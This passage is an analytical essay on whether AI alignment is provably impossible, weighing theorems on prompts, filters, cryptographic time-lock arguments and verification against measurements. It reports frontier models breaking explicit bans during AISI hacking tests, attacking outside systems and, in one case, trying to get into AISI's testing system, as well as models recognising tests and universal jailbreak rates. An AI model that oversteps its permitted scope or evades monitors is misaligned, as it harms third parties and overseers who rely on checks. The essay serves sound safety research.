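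Wolf and colleagues estimated the parameters on Llama models for two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They found β between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) between 18 and 30, which puts α between about one in 10 trillion and one in 66 million. These values imply prompts of roughly one to six sentences. However, nobody can extract the components from a real model, so they used a separate model, fine-tuned to behave badly, in place of P₋.

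They also found that β was about five times as large in the aligned model as in the pretrained one, and conjectured that alignment makes a behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If alignment cut α from one in 100 to one in a trillion while β grew fivefold, log(1/α)/β would rise by only 20%.

Any model can be described as a mixture, so that part of the theorem assumes very little. The stronger assumption is that the ill-behaved component stays bad after every prompt. Suppose a model produces a harmful sentence one time in a million, regardless of what came before. Alignment has not removed the behaviour, but no prompt can make it more frequent. The theorem does not apply to this model, because a component that was harmful for k sentences in a row would have a weight of only 10⁻⁶ᵏ, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. The theorem therefore covers persistent behaviour, such as imitating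 a malicious character, but not isolated slips. Persistence is plausible for language models because they adapt to the preceding text.

Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might work as a safeguard in theory. But their formula gives a length sufficient to elicit a harmful answer, and a shorter prompt may also work. In the example, five sentences leave the odds at 1 to 10 only if no sentence is more than ten times as probable under P₋. Since β is an average, the theorem does not rule out a single sentence having a much larger effect.

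If its assumptions hold, the theorem supports the weak reading of the impossibility claim, because no alignment method can guarantee safety against every prompt while α is above zero. But the theorem does not depend on accuracy, and it applies equally to poor and excellent models that have an ill-behaved component. Any connection with accuracy has to come from pretraining, because a base model that predicts web text well must also predict abusive web text, and so starts with α above zero.

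### From "some prompt exists" to a failure rate

A failure rate depends on which prompts people send:

failure rate = sum over all prompts x of P(someone sends x) × P(harmful answer to x).

A theorem that some harmful prompt exists shows only that at least one prompt has a high probability of producing a harmful answer. The theorem would hold both for a system in which one of a million possible prompts produces a harmful answer and for a system in which 1,000 of them do.

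| Who writes the prompts | Chance of a harmful answer, system A | Chance of a harmful answer, system B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends one random prompt | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Someone who sends 100 random prompts | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Someone who already knows a harmful prompt | 100% | 100% |

The existence theorem holds for both systems, although B is a thousand times as dangerous for ordinary users. It holds whether the failure rate is one in a million or 100%.

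Wolf and colleagues also prove, in an extension of their theorem, that prompts drawn at random from the ill-behaved component mislead the model with high probability. Neither ordinary users nor attackers draw their prompts from that distribution, so this probability is not the model's failure rate in use.

### Alignment that keeps every answer possible

Many alignment methods, including RLHF, maximise a reward under a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If λ is the strength of the penalty on this distance, the ideal result is

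new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(reward/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before alignment remains possible afterwards. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such methods support-preserving and prove that if the original model gives harmful answers any probability, the aligned model does too.

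This result follows almost directly from the definition and sets no minimum on the remaining probability of a harmful answer. Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully 1% of the time. With λ = 1 and a safe answer that scores 10 points higher, the harmful share falls to about one in 2.2 million. If the difference is 20 points, it falls to one in 48 billion. A machine that types random letters and spaces also has a positive probability of producing any harmful text, about 10⁻¹⁴³ for a text of 100 characters, so a positive probability is not evidence of practical danger. Dutt and colleagues also exclude methods that set some probabilities to exactly zero, which a developer can do by forbidding certain outputs.

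Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ask how much reward a method can gain for a given distance from the original model. They prove that for the ideal aligned model

gain in average reward = λ × (KL(aligned, original) + KL(original, aligned)).

The two divergences differ because each averages over a different model's answers. Suppose half of the original model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. With λ = 1, the harmful share falls from 50% to 27%, the average reward rises by 0.23, and the two divergences are 0.11 and 0.12. With λ = 0.1, the harmful share falls to about one in 22,000.

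The same measure shows how far a model must move to remove a behaviour completely. If the original model gives a harmful answer with probability p, deleting the harmful answers and rescaling the rest produces a divergence from the original of

−log(1 − p).

This is 0.01 when p is 1%, 0.69 when p is 50%, and 4.6 when p is 99%. Removing behaviour that the original model rarely shows therefore requires only a small departure from that model. A larger departure is needed for prompts that the original almost always answers harmfully, which are the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem.

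Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate the ideal trade-off from the original model's answers alone, before any alignment. They compared three methods with this ideal, using one dataset about safety and another about summaries. Generating N answers and choosing the one with the highest reward came close to the ideal at every N. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods that change the model's parameters, remained well below it. Choosing the best answer, however, requires the developer to generate N answers to every request.

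This result weakens the middle reading, that securing a model greatly reduces its accuracy. If current training methods fall short of the limit, part of the loss that developers observe comes from those methods and is avoidable. The evidence is indirect because closeness to the original model is only a rough proxy for accuracy. The result doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' proof that choosing the best of n answers can fail, because their theorem concerns the worst prompt and this result concerns the average over a dataset.

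The limit also assumes that the reward correctly identifies harmful answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from a faulty reward can grow as its errors get larger and as λ gets smaller. Under mild assumptions, averaging n reward models makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves it. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all the models shared.

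### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter can block harmful answers that an aligned model still produces, if it detects them. Dutt and colleagues consider filters that can query the model at most q times per prompt. They state that with every such filter, the share of answers that are harmful is at least some positive constant.

As worded, this claim cannot be right, because a filter that replaced every answer with a refusal would exclude every harmful answer. If the filter must instead return one of q sampled answers, even a perfect filter fails when all of them are harmful. If each answer is independently harmful with probability p, this happens with probability pᑫ. With p = 10%, that is once in 10,000 prompts for q = 4 and once in 10¹⁶ for q = 16. If every possible answer to a prompt is harmful, extra samples don't help, but a filter that is allowed to refuse can still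 avoid harm.

A more serious limit arises when the filter cannot tell which answers are harmful. Dutt and colleagues outline a proof that for some classes of harmful content, a filter that learns only averages from m queries leaves a harmful share of at least the order of

d/m,

where d measures the complexity of the class. More precisely, d is the largest number of items that the rules in the class can divide into harmful and harmless in every possible way. With d = 1,000 and a million queries, the minimum is of the order of 0.1%, and ten times as many queries reduce it to a tenth. It is a minimum for a fixed number of queries, and here too the filter must have a reason not to refuse everything.

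Another of their theorems, which relies on cryptography, counts refusing everything as a large error. It measures how far a filter's results are from those of an ideal filter, which deletes the harmful answers and keeps the proportions of all the others. For certain constructed models, no efficient filter gets within some fixed distance of the ideal, so each one must either pass harmful answers or block useful ones. Dutt and colleagues write that they do not claim alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe. In their experiments, the measured harm stopped falling as they allowed more queries, but they identified harm by keywords, without human judges. A keyword rule that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers would keep the measured harm at 2% even for a perfect system.

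The cryptographic argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. One kind depends on repeated squaring. For example, starting with 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder on division by 77 each time, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can get there in two squarings, but no shortcut is known for a very large number with secret factors, and each squaring needs the result of the one before.

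Ball and colleagues prove that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter does not. Three conditions are essential:

- The filter must be significantly faster than the model. One that spent as much computation could solve the puzzle too.
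- It must let innocent prompts through.
- There must be very many innocent prompts. If a service accepted only 1,000 fixed questions, its developer could test each of them in advance.

Ball and colleagues defend the condition on speed by asking why anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model would still use the untrusted model. But a developer might accept twice as much computation to get an independent check, and a system can be good at recognising harm without being good at the model's task.

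Ball and colleagues prove that a filter that inspects answers may fail even if it uses more computation than the model. Given any model, they construct a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This definition is made for the proof, much like the artificial "truth" in the diagonal argument about hallucination. A reader can recognise many real harms, such as insults, from the text. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose effects are hard to foresee. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

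They accept that their constructed models may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, a thief stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had looked like a theoretical curiosity. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, though it does not show that any existing language model resembles the construction. They conclude that safety has to involve the model's internal workings because external filters can't provide it alone. That conclusion would change where developers put their safeguards, but it does not support the strong reading that safe and highly accurate models cannot exist.

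### Gödel's theorem and harmful prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes the much broader claim that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The argument extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. The theorem shows that any sufficiently strong, consistent set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Such a statement is true for infinitely many harmful prompts, because only finitely many programs have length n or less. Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some x. A program could search through all proofs and output the first such x it found. This program needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about log₂(n) binary digits to write. For a large n, the program is therefore shorter than n and yet outputs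 x, which contradicts the statement, so the checker cannot prove it for any x.

The checker cannot prove the length of the shortest program that outputs x, but a filter can work without that fact. For example, a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "explosive" blocks infinitely many prompts, as the proof requires. For many of these prompts, nobody can prove how long the shortest program is, yet a simple scan for the word catches every prompt the policy forbids. The policy would be a bad one because people can ask for dangerous things in other words, but this flaw is not a consequence of Gödel's theorem.

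Vassilev's version for models with a limited prompt length has a further problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about x is false, yet Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as confirmation of the theorem. Vassilev points out that the proofs don't show attackers how to find harmful prompts, and recommends that developers keep searching for such prompts and updating their policies.

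A related result by Glukhov and colleagues uses Rice's theorem, which proves that no single procedure can decide whether any given program's behaviour has a particular nontrivial property. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes the result as an important limit that is difficult to apply to real models. One reason is that Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas a developer can make a model stop after a fixed number of tokens and inspect its output.

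### Safe models of measure zero

Yao (2025), in the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, claims that the robustly safe settings of a neural network's parameters have measure zero. This means that a setting chosen at random has no chance of being robustly safe, just as a point chosen at random on a line has no chance of being one particular point. Yao concludes that training will almost never find a robustly safe setting.

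The proof defines a safety margin, requires it to be at least ε, and assumes that it changes continuously with the parameters. It then argues that a small change to the parameters can always push the margin below ε. This step is valid only if the margin is exactly ε. If ε is 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, continuity guarantees that every sufficiently small change keeps the margin above 0.1, so nearby settings are also safe.

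For example, suppose a model has one parameter w between 0 and 1, and becomes dangerous when w reaches 1. If safety requires a margin of 0.1, w must be at most 0.9, so a random setting is safe 90% of the time. Yao's own simulation also counts against the claim if "safe" means having a low probability of harm. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the 1% threshold. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

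Training can easily reach a set of measure zero, because it does not choose parameters at random. Suppose a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is safe only when both are 0, which is a single point in the plane. If the training error is w₁² + w₂², the gradient is (2w₁, 2w₂). Subtracting half the gradient from the parameters gives exactly (0, 0), so a single training step can reach the safe point from anywhere. Yao's argument about training assumes that paths are "generic", meaning that they have no particular tendency to move toward the safe set, but safety training is designed to create that tendency.

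Yao also argues from the number of possible functions. Four yes/no inputs can be combined in 16 ways, and there are 65,536 ways to label those combinations safe or unsafe, so if only one labelling is acceptable, a random choice almost always fails. But the same reasoning would also prove that no model can learn to add, since only one of the possible functions gives the right answer everywhere.

### Worst cases and restricted systems

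Yao's argument about verification has a sounder basis. Any logical formula with m yes/no variables can be turned into a policy that is safe on an input when the formula is true and unsafe when it is false. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete. A single counterexample therefore quickly proves a policy unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm safety in every case. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs, far too many to try.

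The proof covers only permitted error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where even one bad input among the 2ᵐ possible inputs is too many. Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, and says this rate falls within the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 2⁻ᵐ only when m is 29 or less. In that case there are at most 537 million inputs, and a computer that tests a million per second could check them all in nine minutes.

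For longer inputs, a developer can estimate the error rate by testing a random sample. If 3,000 independent tests find no failure, the rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below one in a billion is far more work, since it takes about three billion tests without a failure, but the number of tests does not grow with m. The estimate applies only to inputs that resemble the tests. An attacker who searches for the rare failures can find them much more often than random sampling would, so a guarantee for every input would be valuable.

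Such guarantees are possible for restricted systems. Suppose a program adds up weights for 300 yes/no inputs and is safe as long as the total never exceeds 10. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ combinations is impossible, but the largest total is the sum of the positive weights, so at most 300 additions show whether the program is safe for every combination. The general problem remains intractable because it includes policies without this structure. Yao accepts that developers can keep verification feasible by limiting what a system can express.

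Spelda and Stritecky suggest that intractability may help protect a model's alignment from attackers. They treat answering a restricted request as a learning problem and ask how many mistakes the model could make relative to its safest answer. For example, if eight safe answers are possible and each mistake rules out half of those remaining, the model makes at most three mistakes. Under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient method can even approximate this maximum for every set of answers. They argue that attackers who cannot see the safe answers face the same difficulty and so can't easily predict how to break the alignment. This protection is limited because an attacker needs only one harmful answer and can look for it by trial and error, without knowing the maximum. The result also concerns the worst case, so a particular set of safe answers may be easy to analyse.

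A developer can also restrict only the model's outputs. If a customer service system must choose one of 50 replies that people have approved, it cannot produce any other text, whatever the prompt or the model contains. Forbidden texts then have a probability of exactly zero, so neither Dutt and colleagues' result on preserved answers nor Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to them. An approved reply can still be wrong for a particular customer, and the system cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw. The restriction may reduce usefulness only slightly for questions about opening hours and refunds, but a system that writes new programs or essays could not work this way.

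## How impossibility claims can be tested against measurements

A few of the proofs behind the impossibility claim contain errors, but most are valid, and no measurement can refute a valid theorem. Measurements can still show that a theorem's assumptions do not hold for language models, or that its bound is too weak to matter for them. For example, anyone who walks at 6 kilometres per hour or less needs at least an hour to cover 6 kilometres. A person who covers the distance in 20 minutes does not refute this, because the assumption about speed did not hold for them. The bound is also correct for a person who takes five hours, but it accounts for only one of those hours.

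### From a theorem to a number

A test of an impossibility claim has five steps:

1. Write down every assumption, including what counts as an error and what an attacker can do.
2. Measure the quantities that the theorem mentions, such as the share of dishonest contributors.
3. Compute the bound in the units that a test of the model would use.
4. Compare it with the best system anyone has built, because a poor system may fail for reasons unrelated to the theorem.
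5. Repeat the comparison for models of different sizes.

The theorem on calibration and false statements is the easiest to test against measurements. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in a training set appear there exactly once, and the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points. Ignoring the allowance for chance, the theorem implies that at least 14.5% of the model's answers will give a wrong date. A developer can check this by asking the model 10,000 birthday questions. If 16% of the answers are wrong, the bound accounts for nearly all the errors. If 45% are wrong, about two thirds of the errors must have some other cause. If only 3% are wrong, at least one assumption has failed. For example, the test questions might concern more famous people than the training text does.

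Most of the other bounds are harder to test. Those on private and robust averages prove that the error is large in the worst case, meaning for at least one set of inputs, so a model that does better on ordinary text does not contradict them. To apply such a bound to a real model, somebody would have to show that ordinary text resembles the worst case.

Some bounds also contain an unknown constant, so a single comparison is uninformative, but comparing models of different sizes can still help. Suppose a secure model must lose at least c × d in accuracy, where d is its number of parameters and c is unknown. If secure models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters all lose 4 percentage points, then c × 100 billion is at most 4 points. The bound therefore accounts for at most 0.04 points of the smallest model's loss, and the rest must have another cause. A loss that grew in proportion to d would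 fit the bound, but a weakness in the training method could produce the same pattern.

How measurements can test an impossibility claim depends on how the claim is read. The weak reading is that no method can guarantee safety at arbitrarily high accuracy. Tests on a finite number of models cannot refute it, because it concerns guarantees, but they can help establish whether its assumptions are true of language. The middle reading is that securing a model greatly reduces its accuracy. Supporting it requires a computed bound on the loss that is large in units users care about, because a better method might avoid a large measured loss. One secure model that lost little accuracy would refute this reading for that kind of safety. The strong reading is that safe and highly accurate models cannot exist. A single such model would refute it, but somebody would first have to establish that the model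 was safe.

### Assumptions, predictions and findings

The table applies this procedure to the main arguments.

| Argument | Assumption to check | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Accuracy requires an exact fit to the training data | Accurate models have room for most of their data | A typical 8-billion-parameter model has room for at most about a fifth of one per cent |
| Privacy | Training needs an accurate average in all d directions | Large private models are inaccurate | VaultGemma, with a billion parameters, is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier |
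| Differences between contributors | Honest gradients differ as much as the length limit allows | A few dishonest contributors can cause a large error | Nobody has measured these differences for users of a large language model |
| Fabricated documents | Harm depends on the share of fabricated data | Clean data dilutes an attack | 250 documents made models of four sizes produce gibberish, but backdoors for harmful commands did not survive later training at that number |
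| False statements | The model is calibrated and the facts are arbitrary | Errors rise with the share of facts seen once | They did in small models, at about half that share; a model that abstains can avoid them |
| Alignment | A persistently ill-behaved component keeps some probability | Some prompt brings the behaviour back | Estimates for Llama models imply prompts of one to six sentences, but not a failure rate in ordinary use |

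The theorems on averages, which are central to the argument of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, have the least evidence. A developer could collect this evidence during an ordinary training run by computing a separate gradient for each of, say, 10,000 contributors at several points. These gradients would provide the main quantities missing from the bounds, which are the length of the average gradient and the distance of each contributor's gradient from it. Repeating the measurements for several model sizes would show whether disagreement grows with the number of parameters. Web pages often do not identify their authors, so the developer might have to treat each website as one contributor.

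### Safety scores and capability scores

Another approach is to measure safety and accuracy in many models and see whether one falls as the other rises. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and medical questions, into one capability score. They weighted the tests to separate the models as much as possible, and the score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety test, which is 100% if a more capable model always has a better safety score and −100% if it always has a worse one.

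| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| It avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| It resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| It does not simply repeat the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules.)

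More capable models were therefore safer by some measures and less safe by others. The strongest correlations are the least surprising, because recognising moral considerations and misconceptions takes knowledge, and the weapons test is a knowledge test with the score reversed. Only the correlations for jailbreaks and for repeating the user's opinions provide much evidence about how models behave.

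Some correlations come from the way a score is defined. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its results, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a purer measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%. A model that is right 90% of the time and always claims to be 90% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% confident. But the Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Because a lower score is better, the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though both are equally well calibrated.

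Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined largely measured general capability, so developers could present gains in capability as progress in safety. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, are now several generations old. More fundamentally, a correlation cannot settle the impossibility claim because it describes the general trend, whereas an impossibility result has to hold even for the best model. If nine out of ten highly capable models are unsafe and the tenth is safe, capability and safety may have a strong negative correlation, but the tenth model still shows that high capability does not rule out safety.

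### Differences between recent models

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They sent each model harmful requests, with and without various attacks, and measured how often it gave an unsafe response. Another language model judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict.

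Among the models tested, there was no consistent relationship between size and safety. In most families the larger models were more vulnerable, but in Google's Gemma family they were safer. The safest model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which did better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model in the same family with about six times as many parameters.

Training made more difference than size. Distillation, here meaning training a model on a stronger model's worked reasoning to improve its own, generally made models less safe. Under one type of attack, it raised Llama-3.1-70B's rate of unsafe responses from 7.9% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how much of the training data developers devote to reasoning and how much to safety, and they recommend making safety an explicit goal at every stage.

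Newer Qwen and Mistral models, by contrast, were much safer than their predecessors. Li and colleagues believe that the developers improved safety and capability together, although their chart compares safety with model size, not accuracy. But three other models from 2025 were less safe than Llama-3.1-8B, which was about a year older.

Among commercial models, the interface sometimes mattered as much as the model. Without an attack, DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe responses to 40.58% of one set of harmful requests through a text-completion interface and 1.73% through a chat interface, although its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both. With an attack, its text-completion rate rose to 93.46%, compared with 3.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.19% for GPT-5.2.

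The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. On another set of requests, 13.3% of Qwen3-32B's final answers were unsafe, but 21.9% of its responses were unsafe when the reasoning also counted. A developer who hides the reasoning from users might reasonably prefer the first figure.

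The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' capability with their resistance to attack in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It measured resistance using attacks from a public competition and capability using a test of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

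AISI also measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes for one model, using a publicly known weakness, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another model released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

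The nonprofit FAR.AI later compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are consistent with AISI's earlier ones because FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts also developed new ones.

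Safety does not fall steadily as capability rises. More capable models contain more potentially dangerous knowledge, but whether an attacker can extract it depends largely on the developer's work. Leading models differ greatly in safety, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mathematical limit is currently the main obstacle.

### Improving both, or trading one for the other

Comparing different developers' models cannot show whether a safety method reduces accuracy, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test is to measure one model's accuracy, harmful answers and needless refusals before and after applying the method. Refusals matter because a model that rejects every request about chemistry will do well against attacks but won't help chemists with legitimate work.

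The loss probably varies with the kind of harm. AISI suggests that developers can more easily block misuse without harming useful work when the blocked category has few legitimate uses. Few people need detailed help with a biological weapon, but cybersecurity is harder because defenders need to find the same weaknesses as attackers. AISI also describes early evidence that leaving some harmful sources out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but it is unclear how precisely this works in practice.

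If a new method improves both safety and accuracy, the earlier model was not at a limit. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 75% while its rate of harmful answers falls from 20% to 10%. Then no valid bound made the 20% rate unavoidable at 70% accuracy, unless the new method breaks one of the bound's assumptions. But a limit may still exist at higher accuracy, so a series of such improvements can weaken the middle reading without refuting the weak one.

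### Acting outside the permitted scope

Models can also be unsafe in a way that the theorems on privacy and poisoning do not address. In July 2026, AISI reported on tests in which it gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic simulated hacking tasks with rules about what they could do. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counted a model as cheating if it tried to complete a task by breaking an explicit ban or going beyond the permitted scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models did so unprompted, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. For example, they searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems outside the exercise.

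Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. One model, given a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. AISI believes this might have worked against weaker security.

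These failures can occur without a leaked secret or a fabricated document. The privacy theorems concern how much a model reveals about its contributors, and the poisoning theorems concern how far it departs from what honest contributors jointly want or write. A model could do perfectly on both measures and still break into the wrong computer because that was the quickest way to finish a task. The theorem on persistent bad behaviour is more relevant, but it shows that some prompt can mislead a model, whereas these models broke the rules while working on ordinary test tasks.

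AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributes much of the cheating to the details of how developers train their models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. If both models had a similar number of runs, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. CyberScoop adds that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because newer models may learn more effective ways to cheat.

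Cheating can also make safety and accuracy appear to conflict. Suppose two models can each solve 50 of 100 tasks within the rules, and one of them solves ten more by breaking them. A test that counts only completed tasks gives the models scores of 50 and 60, so obeying the rules seems to lower the score by ten points. The difference disappears if the test rejects solutions that break the rules. But those solutions have to be detected, and AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable, since AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, so later tests may miss more cheating.

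### Whether any test can show that a model is safe

A test can show that a model is unsafe by finding one serious failure. Showing that a model is safe is harder, and some critics consider it impossible. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that there are too many possible prompts to test, and that people constantly invent new ones. They cite a report that 15% of each day's Google searches have never been made before. They also describe a study of YouTube in which a search for "climate change" returned scientific material but a search for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific material, so an auditor who tried only the first phrase would have reached the wrong conclusion.

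In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan makes the more radical claim that researchers can never verify that a model shares human values. His reason is that any finite set of test results is consistent with infinitely many rules the model might have learned. For example, a model that always tells the truth would pass the same tests as one that tells the truth only until it gains power over humanity. Arvan argues that adequate behaviour can come only from the kinds of incentives and deterrents society uses for people, such as policing.

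This argument is too broad, because it applies to every prediction from past observations. Every sunrise so far fits both the rule that the sun rises daily and the rule that it will stop rising next Tuesday, but the first rule is more likely. The argument also counts against Arvan's own remedy, since a deterrent that has always worked might stop working tomorrow. But his example does identify a real difficulty, because nobody can safely give a model power over humanity to see what it does.

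The objection about the number of prompts has the same statistical answer as Yao's argument about verification, which is to test a random sample. If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model fails each test independently with probability 1/10,000 or more, the chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 tests is at most (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000, or about 0.0498. A run of 30,000 tests without a failure therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

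The formula does not depend on the number of possible prompts. It also covers new prompts, as long as the sample includes them in the same proportion as users' prompts do. If 15% of users' prompts are new, a random sample of 30,000 contains about 4,500 new ones. Zero failures among those would put the failure rate for new prompts below about 1 in 1,500.

The limit becomes much weaker if the tests are imperfect:

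| What happened in 30,000 tests | Limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| No failures | 1 in 10,000 |
| One failure | 1 in 6,300 |
| No failures seen, but the judge misses half of all harmful answers | 1 in 5,000 |
| No failures, but the prompts are 300 independent ones with 100 trivial variations each | 1 in 100 |

Even a rate of 1 harmful answer per 10,000 prompts may be too high, because a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would produce 10,000 harmful answers daily.

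The calculation also requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive. If people start using the model differently, or the developer changes it, the old result no longer applies. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe an automatic translation system that stopped assigning genders to genderless Turkish pronouns after press coverage in 2018, but showed the same problem with Hungarian in 2021. A model might also behave differently if it recognises a test. AISI reports that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, although by December 2025 it had not caught any model deliberately underperforming in its tests. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling real conversations, but not for situations that have never occurred, such as the one Arvan describes.

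Most importantly, the calculation does not cover prompts that an adversary chooses, which can succeed far more often than random ones. In FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the 1,000 random attacks (1.8%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 231 of the 500 expert-guided attacks (46%). On Grok 4.5, the rates were 6.3% and 77%. For Claude Fable 5, finding none in 1,000 random attacks puts the rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks assembled in the same random way, and an expert with a new technique might succeed on the first attempt.

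A better measure of security against adversaries is the effort they need, such as the seven hours AISI's experts spent on one model. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with its method cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 on each of the other two models without finding one. These figures are not guarantees, since a cleverer attacker might need less, but they let a developer compare the cost of an attack with what an attacker could gain from it.

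Whether a test could refute the strong reading depends on what "safe" means. Testing can provide good evidence that a model rarely fails in ordinary use and is hard to attack, but no amount of testing can show that no prompt will ever mislead it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to certify large models before developers may sell them, with the burden of proof on the developers. By their own account, however, no highly accurate model could pass if regulators accepted only proven guarantees. A workable certificate would have to specify a maximum failure rate, the uses it covers, and how much effort an attack must take.
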